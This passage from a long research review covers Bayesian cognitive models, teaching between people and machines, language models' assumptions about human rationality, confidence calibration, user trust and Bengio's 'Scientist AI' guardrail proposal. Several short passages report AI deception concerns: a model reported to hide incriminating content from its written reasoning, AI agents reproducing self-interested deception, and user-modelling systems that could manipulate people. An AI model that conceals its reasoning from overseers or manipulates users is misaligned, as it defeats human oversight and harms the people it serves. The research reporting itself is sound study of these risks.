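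Larger programs are harder to read. Each of Tenenbaum's 5,084 hypotheses is simple, and a computer can list the few with the highest posterior probabilities. But the labels became unreliable once Lake and colleagues fitted half a million settings to people's answers. Their sparse decomposition makes a network easier to read, but it describes only the network's answers, not the steps that produced them.

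Reading a program also does not reveal how accurately a computer carries out the inference. For the player with four possible rules, the posterior probability of "multiples of 10" was 0.94 after four round numbers. A system that estimated this probability from five independent samples would draw that rule all five times in about 73% of runs, and would then report a probability of 1. To inspect such a system properly, people need to know the inference method and the number of samples, and should compare the results of several runs.

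The labels in code written by a language model may also be misleading. A variable called "effort" represents effort only if the calculations treat it that way. An advantage over a network is that a person can read the code and find mistakes such as the missing average speed in some of Llama's canoe-race programs. But a system that writes a new program for every question may produce more code than anyone has time to check. A reader also can't tell from the code why the language model included some variables and omitted others, because that depends on the model's weights.

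### Describing language models with models of people

Ku and colleagues argue that psychologists' methods are useful for language models too, especially when companies keep the weights secret, because psychologists have always had to study a system whose workings they could not read. One approach starts from the problem a system was trained to solve. A system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, which fits GPT-4's trouble with uncommon numbers when it counted letters. Similarly, when GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple cipher, it was right 51% of the time if the answer was a likely sentence and 13% if it was an unlikely string of words.

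Researchers can also use a Bayesian model to measure what a system expects. Suppose a cake has been in the oven for 30 minutes and someone asks how long it will bake in total. A Bayesian's answer depends on a prior for baking times, so researchers can collect many such answers from a system and work backwards to the prior that would produce them. Ku and colleagues describe studies that did this with GPT-4. The recovered prior can usefully summarize the system's expectations even if nothing inside the system resembles Bayes' rule.

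A description of the ideal solution is also informative where it fails. Under probability theory, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. GPT-4's judgments systematically broke rules like this one, in ways that resembled people's errors. A description of the ideal solution cannot explain those errors, so researchers have to look for a mechanism. These results may not hold for current models, but researchers can repeat the tests on them.

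In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) fitted the same cognitive model to people and language models. In their game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and green otherwise, while the other three show red and green equally often. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then names the biased one. Up to three buttons are unavailable in each round. Forty-six people played 100 games each on a screen, and every language model played at least 1,400 games in text.

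A red result multiplies the odds that a button, rather than any one of the others, is the biased one by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and a green result multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The cognitive model starts from this ideal updating rule and uses four variables to describe how a player departs from it.

| Variable | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Whether early or late results count for more | Two reds from one button should give odds of 3.24 to 1, but a player for whom the first counts half gets 2.41 to 1 |
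| Strategy | How strongly the player acts on the evidence | At odds of 3.24 to 1, a value of 0 means choosing at random, and a value of 3 means favouring the button by 34 to 1 |
| Choice bias | Preferences that have nothing to do with the evidence | Choosing button A too often |
| Occlusion awareness | How well the player avoids unavailable buttons | Trying to press a covered button |

People named the right button in about 61% of games, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-5 mini, the best language model in the study, did about as well as people. In most of the reasoning models, more reasoning before each answer brought memory closer to the ideal and made the final choice depend more strongly on the evidence. Some models used the evidence they had collected better than people did. But reasoning hardly improved the models' choice of which button to press next, and the best quarter of human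 players did much better at this. Success rates alone would not have shown this difference. On this task, leading models with reasoning also resembled people more closely than models without reasoning that had been fine-tuned on human choices, as Centaur was.

Simulations with the fitted values reproduced the main features of how people and language models played, so the four variables describe behaviour well. They do not establish that people and models share a mechanism, and Guiomar and colleagues warn that similar behaviour may not be enough to conclude that the computations are the same. For example, a person with a rough feeling for which button is best could have the same memory value as a language model that writes out a tally. A model's written reasoning is not guaranteed to show its computation either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model can control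 its written reasoning more than its predecessor could and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

The fitted variables give researchers something specific to look for inside a network. In one game, the evidence first favoured button C and later button A. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b still favoured C with little reasoning but switched to A with more. If the network keeps a running estimate like the one in the cognitive model, its activity should contain a quantity that shifts from C to A at about the same point, and altering that quantity should change its final answer. The weights of gpt-oss-20b are public, so researchers outside OpenAI could run this test.

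## Teaching machines and what they must assume about the teacher

In the game with four buttons, chance decides what the player sees. But when a machine learns from a person, the person may have chosen each example to make a point. An example chosen this way can justify a stronger conclusion than the same example seen by chance, so a machine that is wrong about how the person chose it will draw the wrong conclusion.

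### Teaching as inference

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, treat teaching as two linked problems. The teacher chooses examples that raise the learner's belief in the right answer, and the learner takes this into account. For an example *d* and a hypothesis *h*,

P_teacher(*d*|*h*) ∝ P_learner(*h*|*d*)^α

P_learner(*h*|*d*) ∝ P_teacher(*d*|*h*) × P(*h*)

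The exponent α describes how strongly the teacher prefers the most convincing example. When α is 0, the teacher picks at random from the examples that fit. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout.

Suppose rule 1 covers only item *a*, rule 2 covers *a* and *b*, and the two rules are equally plausible before the learner sees an example. If examples are drawn at random from the items the correct rule covers, the probability of drawing *a* is 1 under rule 1 and 1/2 under rule 2. After seeing *a*, the learner gives rule 1 a probability of 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3.

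Now suppose a teacher knows that the learner reasons this way. A teacher of rule 1 can only show *a*. A teacher of rule 2 can show *a*, after which the learner gives rule 2 a probability of 1/3, or *b*, which raises that probability to 1. If the teacher chooses between the examples in proportion to these probabilities, a teacher of rule 2 shows *a* with probability (1/3)/(1/3 + 1) = 1/4. A learner who knows this gives rule 1 a probability of 1/(1 + 1/4) = 4/5 after seeing *a*, because a teacher of rule 2 would probably have shown *b*.

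The teacher can adapt to this more sophisticated learner, and the learner can adapt again. As they repeat this, the probability of rule 1 rises to 6/7, then 8/9, and approaches 1. In the limit, a teacher of rule 2 always shows *b*. Shafto and colleagues use this limit as their prediction, but they don't claim that people go through the steps.

A learner who expects a teacher is overconfident if the examples are actually random. After seeing *a*, it is 80% sure of rule 1 but right only two-thirds of the time. If rule 2 is true and *a* comes up twice by chance, its belief in the wrong rule rises to 16/17, compared with 4/5 for a learner who expects random examples. The table gives the average log-loss after one example, where lower is better.

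| Source of the example | Learner expects random examples | Learner expects a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| A teacher | 0.340 | 0.313 |
| Chance | 0.477 | 0.514 |

Most of the benefit comes from the teacher's choice of examples, which helps even a learner who doesn't know they were chosen. If the learner expects a teacher, the loss falls by another 0.027 when there is one and rises by 0.037 when there isn't.

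People reason about teachers in roughly this way. In one experiment, Shafto and colleagues asked students to teach the position of a rectangle by marking two points. Students mostly put inside points in the corners and nearly always put outside points close to the edge. Learners drew a rectangle with two inside points near its corners if they believed a teacher had chosen the points, but not if they had picked the points themselves. The prediction was less accurate when one point was inside and one outside, since only learners who had first acted as teachers tended to draw the rectangle with the inside point near a corner.

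A second experiment tested the mistake directly. People saw three lines from a category and judged which other lines belonged to it. Some saw lines that a teacher had picked, which usually covered a wide range of lengths, and others saw three random lines. Shafto and colleagues told half of each group the truth about where the lines came from and misled the other half. People who saw random lines but believed a teacher had picked them accepted the narrowest range of new lines. They apparently took the shortest and longest of the three as the limits of the category, when the random selection had just not included more extreme lines.

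### Showing and doing

People also teach through their actions, and they act differently when they know someone is learning from them. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, had people move through a grid of coloured tiles to a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the player 2 points a step, giving eight possible combinations. Some of the 60 participants earned money only for their own points. The others knew another person would watch their route and then play on a different grid, and that they would also earn money for that person's points.

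People who were showing the task were more likely to visit several safe colours, and to loop over safe tiles more than once. A loop doesn't help the person reach the goal, but it shows an observer that the colour is safe. Ho, Cushman and colleagues explain in a separate paper that such signals depend on a shared understanding, in which the observer recognizes that the person means to convey something as well as to act.

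Ho and colleagues also found that standard inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their actions, works better with demonstrations by people who are deliberately teaching, even though the algorithm does not account for their intent to teach. As in the table, a learner can benefit from good teaching without a model of the teacher.

### When expecting a teacher backfires

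Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether a robot should assume that people are teaching it. In their example, a robot has to find out whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, someone who is just going somewhere is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while someone who is teaching always takes the grass. The robot sees a person on the pavement. A "literal" robot, which assumes that the person is just going somewhere, gives "no walking on the grass" a probability of 2/3, by the same calculation as for items *a* and *b*. A "pedagogic" robot, which assumes that the person is teaching, is certain that grass is forbidden.

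They prove that a literal robot with a teaching person always does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a person who isn't teaching. The proof has three steps:

1. With a teaching person, the pedagogic robot does at least as well as the literal one, because its behaviour is the best response to teaching.
2. With a literal robot, a teaching person does at least as well as one who isn't teaching, because teaching means adapting to that robot.
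3. With a person who isn't teaching, the literal robot does at least as well as the pedagogic one, because its behaviour is the best response to that person.

The four losses in the table follow this order, from 0.313 to 0.514. An engineer choosing between the robots needs to compare what the pedagogic robot gains with teachers to what it loses with everyone else, and the theorem does not establish which is larger. With the numbers in the table, the pedagogic robot is worthwhile only if more than about 57% of people are teaching.

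The stronger argument for the literal robot comes from Ho and colleagues' data. Milli and Dragan gave both robots the participants' routes and checked how often each robot identified the right combination of safe colours. The pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Even with people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, although the difference could have been due to chance.

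One reason is that people vary, and the teaching model described only 70% of the teaching group better than the literal model did. In simulations where 70% of the demonstrators taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate than the literal one, so people must also depart from the teaching model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify.

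They tried giving the pedagogic robot a model that mixed teaching with ordinary behaviour. The new model predicted people's routes much better but did not improve the robot's conclusions. A better forecast of behaviour can even make such conclusions worse, as they show with an example. Suppose a robot has records of two goals and three actions. Goal 1 led to action *x* twice and *y* once, and goal 2 led to *y* twice and *z* four times. Model A gives goal 2 a 1/3 chance of producing *y*, as in the records. Model B gives it 2/3. The models agree about goal 1, and the robot assumes both goals are equally common.

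Model A predicts the actions better, but model B is better at inferring the goals. When the robot sees *y* and uses model A, it gives each goal a probability of 1/2, so the probability of naming the right goal all three times is 1/8, or 0.125. With model B it gives goal 2 a probability of 2/3, and the probability of naming all three correctly rises to 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.148. (The article prints an extra factor of 2/3, which would reverse the result.) Model B does better because its error makes up for the robot not knowing that goal 2 was twice as common as goal 1. A robot that knew this would do better with model A. Improving one part of a Bayesian model can therefore make its inferences worse while another part is still wrong.

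A designer could also learn how people teach from data instead of from a theory of ideal teaching. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) describes people who taught text-matching rules by giving strings that did or did not match. Their examples came in clusters, so they were not independent and their order mattered, contrary to what many learning algorithms assume. An algorithm designed to use these clusters could learn much more easily.

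### Do language models expect too much rationality?

A language model has no equation for how people choose, but we can infer its assumptions from its predictions. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked five models from 2024 to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems from choices13k. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always choosing the gamble with the higher average payoff. People's choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. Part of this difference arises because GPT-4o's predictions were all-or-nothing, like the rule, while the human data were the shares of people choosing each gamble. But GPT-4o's predictions correlated with people's choices at only 0.61.

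More reasoning raised GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with people from 0.60 to 0.64 but also raised its mean squared error from 0.137 to 0.160, so it did not clearly help. Without reasoning, the model's answers sometimes seemed not to depend on the probabilities in the gambles at all. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

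The same models were much better at interpreting choices the way people do. In another experiment, people saw 47 choices between groups of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Choosing that sweet over two others together, for example, is stronger evidence than choosing it over one. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's, or 0.87 when electric shocks replaced the sweets. People's ranking of the choices between sweets almost exactly matched that of a Bayesian who assumes the chooser is rational.

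People tend to interpret others as more rational than they are, and the language models did too. This shared assumption may make a system's interpretations seem natural to its users, but it is a flaw in a system that has to learn what someone wants, because an observer who overestimates people's rationality infers too much from a single choice. Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict choices on the same gambles, so the study doesn't show whether the models overestimate rationality more than people do.

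Newer models may behave differently. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of language models a large set of experiments designed to reveal human biases. On questions about preferences, larger and more advanced models answered more like people. On questions about beliefs, the advanced large models often gave rational answers. But these were the models' own answers, and a model that answers rationally could still correctly predict that people would not.

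### Training on a Bayesian model's guesses

Language models can also fail to learn about the person they are dealing with. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a simulated traveller. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the traveller wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each feature, the traveller may strongly or weakly prefer high or low values, or have no preference. This gives 5⁴ = 625 possible sets of preferences, or 624 without the traveller who has no preferences at all.

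With so few possibilities, a computer can apply Bayes' rule exactly. A simplified assistant might allow for only three types of traveller, who care only about price, only about duration or only about stops. In the first round, the traveller picks the most expensive flight, which is also the shortest and the only one without stops. This rules out the type who cares about price and leaves the other two equally likely. In the second round, two flights have one stop each, and the traveller picks the slightly shorter one. Someone who cares about duration would always pick it, and someone who cares about stops would pick it half the time, so the probability that the traveller cares about duration rises to 2/3.

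Choosing from new sets of three flights, the full Bayesian assistant was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%, GPT-4.1 mini from 40% to 42%, and people playing the assistant from 39% to 47%. Some smaller models did not improve. Asking the models to reason step by step or giving them 30 rounds made no meaningful difference.

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three small language models in two ways. In "oracle" training, the models learned to imitate an assistant that always recommended the flight the traveller wanted. In Bayesian training, they imitated the Bayesian assistant, including its wrong guesses. The table shows accuracy after the last round. None of the models had trained on hotels or shopping.

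| Task | Model | Original | Oracle training | Bayesian training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Web shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% |

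A language model learns more from the Bayesian assistant's guesses than from the oracle's correct answers. The guesses depend only on information that the model also has, so it can probably learn the pattern from fewer examples. In the first round, nothing in the input reveals what the traveller wants, so the oracle's answer looks partly random. By the log-loss argument, enough oracle training should also lead to the Bayesian probabilities. Qiu and colleagues ruled out two other explanations and also credit the Bayesian signal.

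The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, so success there shows only that the skill does not depend on the flight task's wording. Web shopping is a better test because it uses real products with long descriptions, and there was no Bayesian assistant for it. On shopping, the advantage over oracle training was smaller, only three points for Qwen, and models trained directly on the task did better. The three fine-tuned models were small and are no longer current. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether larger models, or models trained to reason in words, would benefit as much.

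### Similar representations

Even a good teacher can fail if the learner arranges items differently from the teacher. Suppose a teacher knows the colours of four items and arranges them in the order A, B, C, D, with A and B red and C and D blue. The teacher reveals the colours of A and D, expecting the learner to give B and C the colour of the nearer one. A learner who uses this method but arranges the items as A, C, B, D will get B and C wrong, because C is then nearer to A and B is nearer to D.

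Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, used larger grids of this kind to vary a teacher's accuracy separately from how closely the teacher's arrangement matched the learner's. In tests with machine teachers and 480 human learners, a closer match generally led to better learning. A teacher with no errors and a match of 0.3 produced about the same results as one with a 40% error rate and a match of 0.8. The pattern was less clear when each category filled a column of the grid, because many people did not simply copy the label of the nearest example. So even a teacher whose representations are similar to the learner's needs to be right about how the learner generalizes.

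In these experiments, machines taught people. Simulations in which machines taught other machines gave similar results, so a machine with human-like representations should also be easier for people to teach, but Sucholutsky and colleagues did not test that. In the simulations, a teacher that chose examples to suit its learners did very well with one learner, but the average result fell quickly as the class grew and its members' representations differed more. A system that learns from many people may face a similar problem if their representations differ.

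*Show or Tell?* reports that when teacher and learner perceive different things, teaching through language suffers more than teaching by demonstration, although demonstrations are less likely to convey fine distinctions.

### Where the benefits come from

*Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should contain explicit models of the people they work with, including their goals, false beliefs and limited resources. It favours Bayesian methods and warns that an AI system's understanding of people may be brittle if developers leave it to emerge from training on other things.

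One clear advantage of an explicit Bayesian design for teaching is that a designer can read and change its assumption about the teacher. In the example with two rules, the designer could make the learner unsure whether anyone is teaching. If the learner starts out thinking that teaching and no teaching are equally likely, rule 1 gets a probability of 0.73 after *a*, between 2/3 and 4/5. But Milli and Dragan's results show that neither an explicit model nor a more flexible one guarantees better conclusions about real people.

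To learn from people, a machine needs accurate assumptions about them. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to state their preferences and then choose flights. The original language models predicted these people's choices well from the first round but learned nothing from later rounds. Most people want cheap flights, and Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* notes that these models often assume everyone does. The Bayesian assistant started by treating all 624 possible sets of preferences as equally likely, and it assumed that each choice faithfully reflected the person's preferences. But people's choices often conflicted with their stated preferences, and the language models that had learned from the Bayesian assistant predicted these choices better than the assistant did.

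A trained network can therefore gain much of the benefit of gradual, evidence-based updating without containing an explicit Bayesian model, even on tasks such as shopping, for which nobody can write one. It can also regain some of the transparency of an explicit model. Qiu and colleagues asked the fine-tuned models to rate a traveller's preferences from 1 to 5, then had separate software choose a flight from those ratings. The resulting recommendations were generally better than the models' own, and a user could check and correct the ratings.

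None of this training prepared the models for users who deliberately teach them. The simulated travellers chose the flight they liked best, without trying to teach the model anything. A real user might pick an unpleasant flight that is only slightly cheaper to show that price matters. A model that treats this choice as an ordinary preference could overestimate how much the user cares about price, while a model that corrects for such exaggeration would underestimate how much price matters to users who choose normally. Testing the models on people who know the assistant is learning from them would show which mistake is more serious.

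## When trust in such a system is justified

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that trust exists only where relying on a system carries risk. For example, a traveller who lets an AI assistant book flights unchecked risks a ticket that costs too much or leaves at the wrong time. Someone who already knows the right answer does not depend on the system, so asking whether they trust it reveals little.

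### What makes trust warranted

On this account, a user trusts an AI system when they believe it will fulfil a particular contract and accept the risk that it won't. The contract is whatever the user relies on the system to do in a given context, such as finding the cheapest direct flight within Europe. A system that does this well might be very bad at judging whether a connection is long enough, so any claim that people should trust an AI system needs to specify the task.

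Trust is warranted if the system's ability to keep the contract causes that trust. Suppose the traveller trusts the assistant because its app looks well made. The trust could turn out to be right, since a large budget may have paid for both a good app and good recommendations, but the traveller would still trust the assistant if the recommendations got worse. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

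Jacovi and colleagues propose testing whether trust in a system is warranted by measuring how much people trust it, making the system better or worse, and measuring their trust again. The more their trust changes in response, the more of it was warranted. Researchers cannot determine this from a questionnaire about feelings of trust alone.

Good average performance is neither sufficient nor always necessary for warranted trust. A system that predicts loan repayment might be right for 80% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones. If the two groups are the same size, its overall accuracy is 50%, no better than a coin flip. The system is useful only to a loan officer who knows this pattern and can therefore rely on it for salaried applicants.

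### The argument from human likeness

If users need to know where a system will succeed, it might help if the system thought as they do. That argument has three premises:

1. People reason roughly as Bayesian models do.
2. People could therefore predict what an AI system built on such a model would do.
3. People can rely appropriately on a system that they can predict.

The claim that people reason roughly like Bayesian models holds up well for some tasks, including the number game and judgments about falling towers. But even in the number game, people's answers contain patterns that the Bayesian model misses.

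Likeness to people is at best one way of making a system predictable, and a shared style of reasoning is not enough by itself. A Bayesian program will surprise its user if its prior is unfamiliar or if it can weigh thousands of hypotheses, which would exhaust a person. People can predict a pocket calculator very well, although it works nothing like a mind.

The step from prediction to reliance is the weakest, because people who can predict a system's answer may still not know whether it is right. In Battaglia and colleagues' first experiment, people judged about 66% of the towers correctly. Suppose an engineer with that accuracy gets a second opinion from an equally accurate system. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right 44% of the time (0.66 × 0.66) and both are wrong 12% of the time, so an answer they agree on is right about 79% of the time. If the system makes exactly the same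 mistakes as the engineer, it is worthless as a check, because they always agree and the answer is still right only 66% of the time. The engineer would probably still find this system more convincing than one whose mistakes are unrelated to their own.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, warn that AI systems with human-like agency could reproduce and amplify harmful human tendencies, including self-interested deception. Knowing how people think offers limited protection against such deception, since people often deceive one another successfully.

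### What people expect of language models

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people predict the performance of existing language models. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks.

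For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates. When they did, they were fairly consistent. BERT, a small language model fine-tuned on these judgments, could predict which pairs would change people's minds. Given one pair that had changed people's minds and one that had not, BERT ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also predicted that wrong answers would change people's expectations 46% of the time and right answers 32%.

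Such generalizations can make a more capable model worse to use. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who recognizes the first model's limits asks it only arithmetic questions and gets only correct answers. The same user assumes that the second model can do all mathematics. If the user asks it all three kinds of question equally often, a third of the answers will be wrong.

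Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with eight real language models, using BERT to estimate people's confidence in the models' answers. The score is higher when people are confident in right answers and doubtful of wrong ones. For a cautious user, who wants to be 99% sure before relying on an answer, wrong answers count 99 times as much as right ones. The table shows scores for five of the eight models.

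| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 falls from best of the eight to worst as the user becomes more cautious. But the differences in the last column are tiny, and they are based on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on estimated beliefs.

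The score also leaves out how many wrong answers each model gave. Vafa and colleagues divide it by the total weight of a model's right and wrong answers, so in the last column it is almost exactly people's average doubt about the questions that the model got wrong. By these figures, people would be about 62% confident in GPT-4's wrong answers and 61% confident in Alpaca's. But if GPT-4 were wrong on 20% of questions and Alpaca on 60% (figures invented for the comparison), a user would still see far fewer convincing mistakes from GPT-4. The result is therefore good evidence that people are no better at spotting a stronger model's failures, but weak evidence that a cautious user would be safer with a weaker model.

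Participants saw only one answer from an unnamed model, and people may have learned more about language models since. The study did not test whether a system designed to resemble people would be easier to predict.

### Confidence that does not reach the user

A user who cannot predict where a system will fail could still rely on it sensibly if each answer came with an accurate estimate of how likely it was to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that language models contain some of this information but do not convey it well.

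One study measured a language model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its own answer. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Participants read each model's explanation of its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

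People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. This may be partly because they expected easier questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. That expectation would not explain why participants had so much trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. With GPT-3.5, participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were about as badly calibrated as the rest.

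In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. People were more confident after longer explanations but no better at recognising the right answers. Their added trust was unwarranted, because the answers were no more accurate. Tenenbaum describes a similar bias, in which people treat fluent language as a sign of intelligence and so underrate people who stutter.

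Steyvers and colleagues selected the judgments in which the wording people read had matched the model's confidence, with "I am not sure" for low confidence, "I am somewhat sure" for moderate, and "I am sure" for high. In these cases, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, because they seldom knew enough to correct the model. Outside an experiment, though, someone who learns that a model is unsure can look for a better source.

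These models are no longer current. Several 2026 studies have tested newer ones, but they measure the models' confidence, not what users infer from it. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models 200 questions and scored their stated probabilities. Two did better than the human tester, but the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, partly on problems that require Bayesian inference, and found that reasoning models gave more nuanced estimates of their confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) points out that a confidence threshold that works with one prompt may not work with another.

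Good calibration alone does not show which answers are wrong. A model that is right 75% of the time and always gives its confidence as 75% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in choosing which answers to check. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives a more realistic example, in which a well-calibrated model has an error rate of 25%. To cut that rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would have to withhold more than half of its correct ones. Out of 100 answers, the user would receive at most 37 right ones and about two wrong ones.

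### Partners that model the user

Collins and colleagues, who favour giving AI systems explicit models of their users, propose "thought partners". Such a system should understand the user's goals, beliefs and limitations, the user should be able to understand the system, and both should share an accurate picture of the world or the task.

WatChat, one of several prototypes, answers questions about why a computer program produced a surprising result. It represents the user's possible misconceptions as faulty versions of the program's rules, infers which one would have led to the user's expectation, and writes an explanation that corrects it. For example, a beginner might be surprised that "2" + "3" gives "23" rather than 5, probably because they think the computer treats digits inside quotation marks as numbers.

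Another prototype, CLIPS, helps with shared tasks by combining inverse planning with a language model. If a cook says, "Can you prepare the vegetables while I knead the dough?", the language model estimates how probable that sentence is under each possible plan. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each plan, and CLIPS can infer that the cook is making pizza and help accordingly. A third system adjusts the events in an animated story to change what an audience will infer about the characters. Collins and colleagues also discuss medicine but write that no medical system yet meets their requirements.

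The prototypes make it plausible that a machine can use a model of its user. Warranted trust depends on whether people learn when to rely on these prototypes, and Collins and colleagues do not report whether they do. They also worry that such systems could make people too dependent. A model of what someone believes can help a system correct a misunderstanding, but also manipulate that person.

Collins and colleagues distinguish between systems that suit people and systems that resemble them. A system that seems human can lead users to attribute intentions to it that it doesn't have. WatChat shows that a system can suit people without resembling them, because it makes an ordinary computer program easier to predict by correcting the user's idea of it. This seems a more promising way to make systems predictable than copying human reasoning, since it doesn't require copying human mistakes.

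### What Bayesian uncertainty guarantees

Proponents of Bayesian AI also expect it to report its uncertainty accurately. In one sense, Bayes' rule guarantees this. Suppose the true rule in the number game is drawn from the model's prior, and the examples are drawn as the model assumes. Then numbers that the model gives a 36% probability of fitting the rule will fit it 36% of the time.

The guarantee fails if the true rule is not among the model's hypotheses. For example, the player from the start of this report considers "even numbers" (prior 0.60), "multiples of 10" (0.10) and "any number" (0.30). The hidden rule is "even numbers up to 50", which the player has not thought of. The first example is 4, which rules out "multiples of 10", and every later example also fits the hidden rule.

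| Examples seen | Belief in "even numbers" | Probability given to 72 | Chance of no example above 50 if "even numbers" were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.9995 | 1 | 0.001 |

After ten examples, the player is almost certain that the rule is "even numbers", which is wrong. The player is also completely certain that 72 fits the rule, although it doesn't. Each example is twice as probable under "even numbers" as under "any number", so more examples only make the player more confident in the better of two wrong answers.

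The last column shows how someone could notice the problem. If "even numbers" were correct, ten examples in a row would all be 50 or below only about once in a thousand times. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another, so a designer has to add a separate check of whether any of them fits the data well enough. Leaving out the true rule does far more damage than considering it unlikely. If the player had given it a prior of just 1%, its probability after ten examples would be over 0.94.

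### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues base a proposal for safe AI on Bayesian reasoning and explicitly reject human likeness as a goal. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals of its own. Its world model generates theories about causes and gives each a posterior probability, using a prior that favours theories with short descriptions. Its inference machine is a neural network that learns to approximate the posterior predictive, largely from artificial data that the world model generates.

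The Scientist AI would treat human statements as evidence to explain. It would record that someone wrote a sentence, then estimate separately whether the sentence is true. A language model trained to imitate text may instead learn to repeat people's lies and mistakes.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. Their system would be intelligent, but it could act only by outputting probabilities, and they intend to train it to have no preference about the effects of its outputs. It could also act as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high.

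Averaging over theories matters for this use. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but an action has a 20% chance of causing a disaster under one and no chance under the other. A system that settled on the second theory would allow the action. A Bayesian system, averaging the two, would estimate the risk at 10% and block the action under any sensible limit.

The main objection is that the system may never find the right theory, and averaging over the wrong ones would not help. If both of the theories in the example were wrong and a third predicted certain disaster, the estimate of 10% would be far too low. The language for theories places no limit on their length, so in principle it could always express the right one, but a network still has to find it. Bengio and colleagues compare this to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, and they acknowledge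 that the search may miss some. They suggest giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed, which would help least with dangers that nobody has foreseen.

They also claim that the system would become more accurate and more trustworthy with more computing power, because training has a single best solution. That is an advantage over training methods that reward a system for appearing to do well. But more computing power for the inference machine only brings its answers closer to those that follow from the theories in the world model. It would not have helped the player in the number game, who had already calculated everything exactly.

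Another difficulty is that the inference machine would still be a neural network that approximates Bayesian answers. McCoy and Griffiths' network came close to a Bayesian model on common strings but failed on long ones. This is a concern because a guardrail matters most in unusual situations. Bengio and colleagues propose putting error margins around the estimated probabilities and using stricter limits where the margins are wide. This should help when the system has found a theory but worked it out imprecisely, though it is less likely to help when the system has missed the theory altogether.

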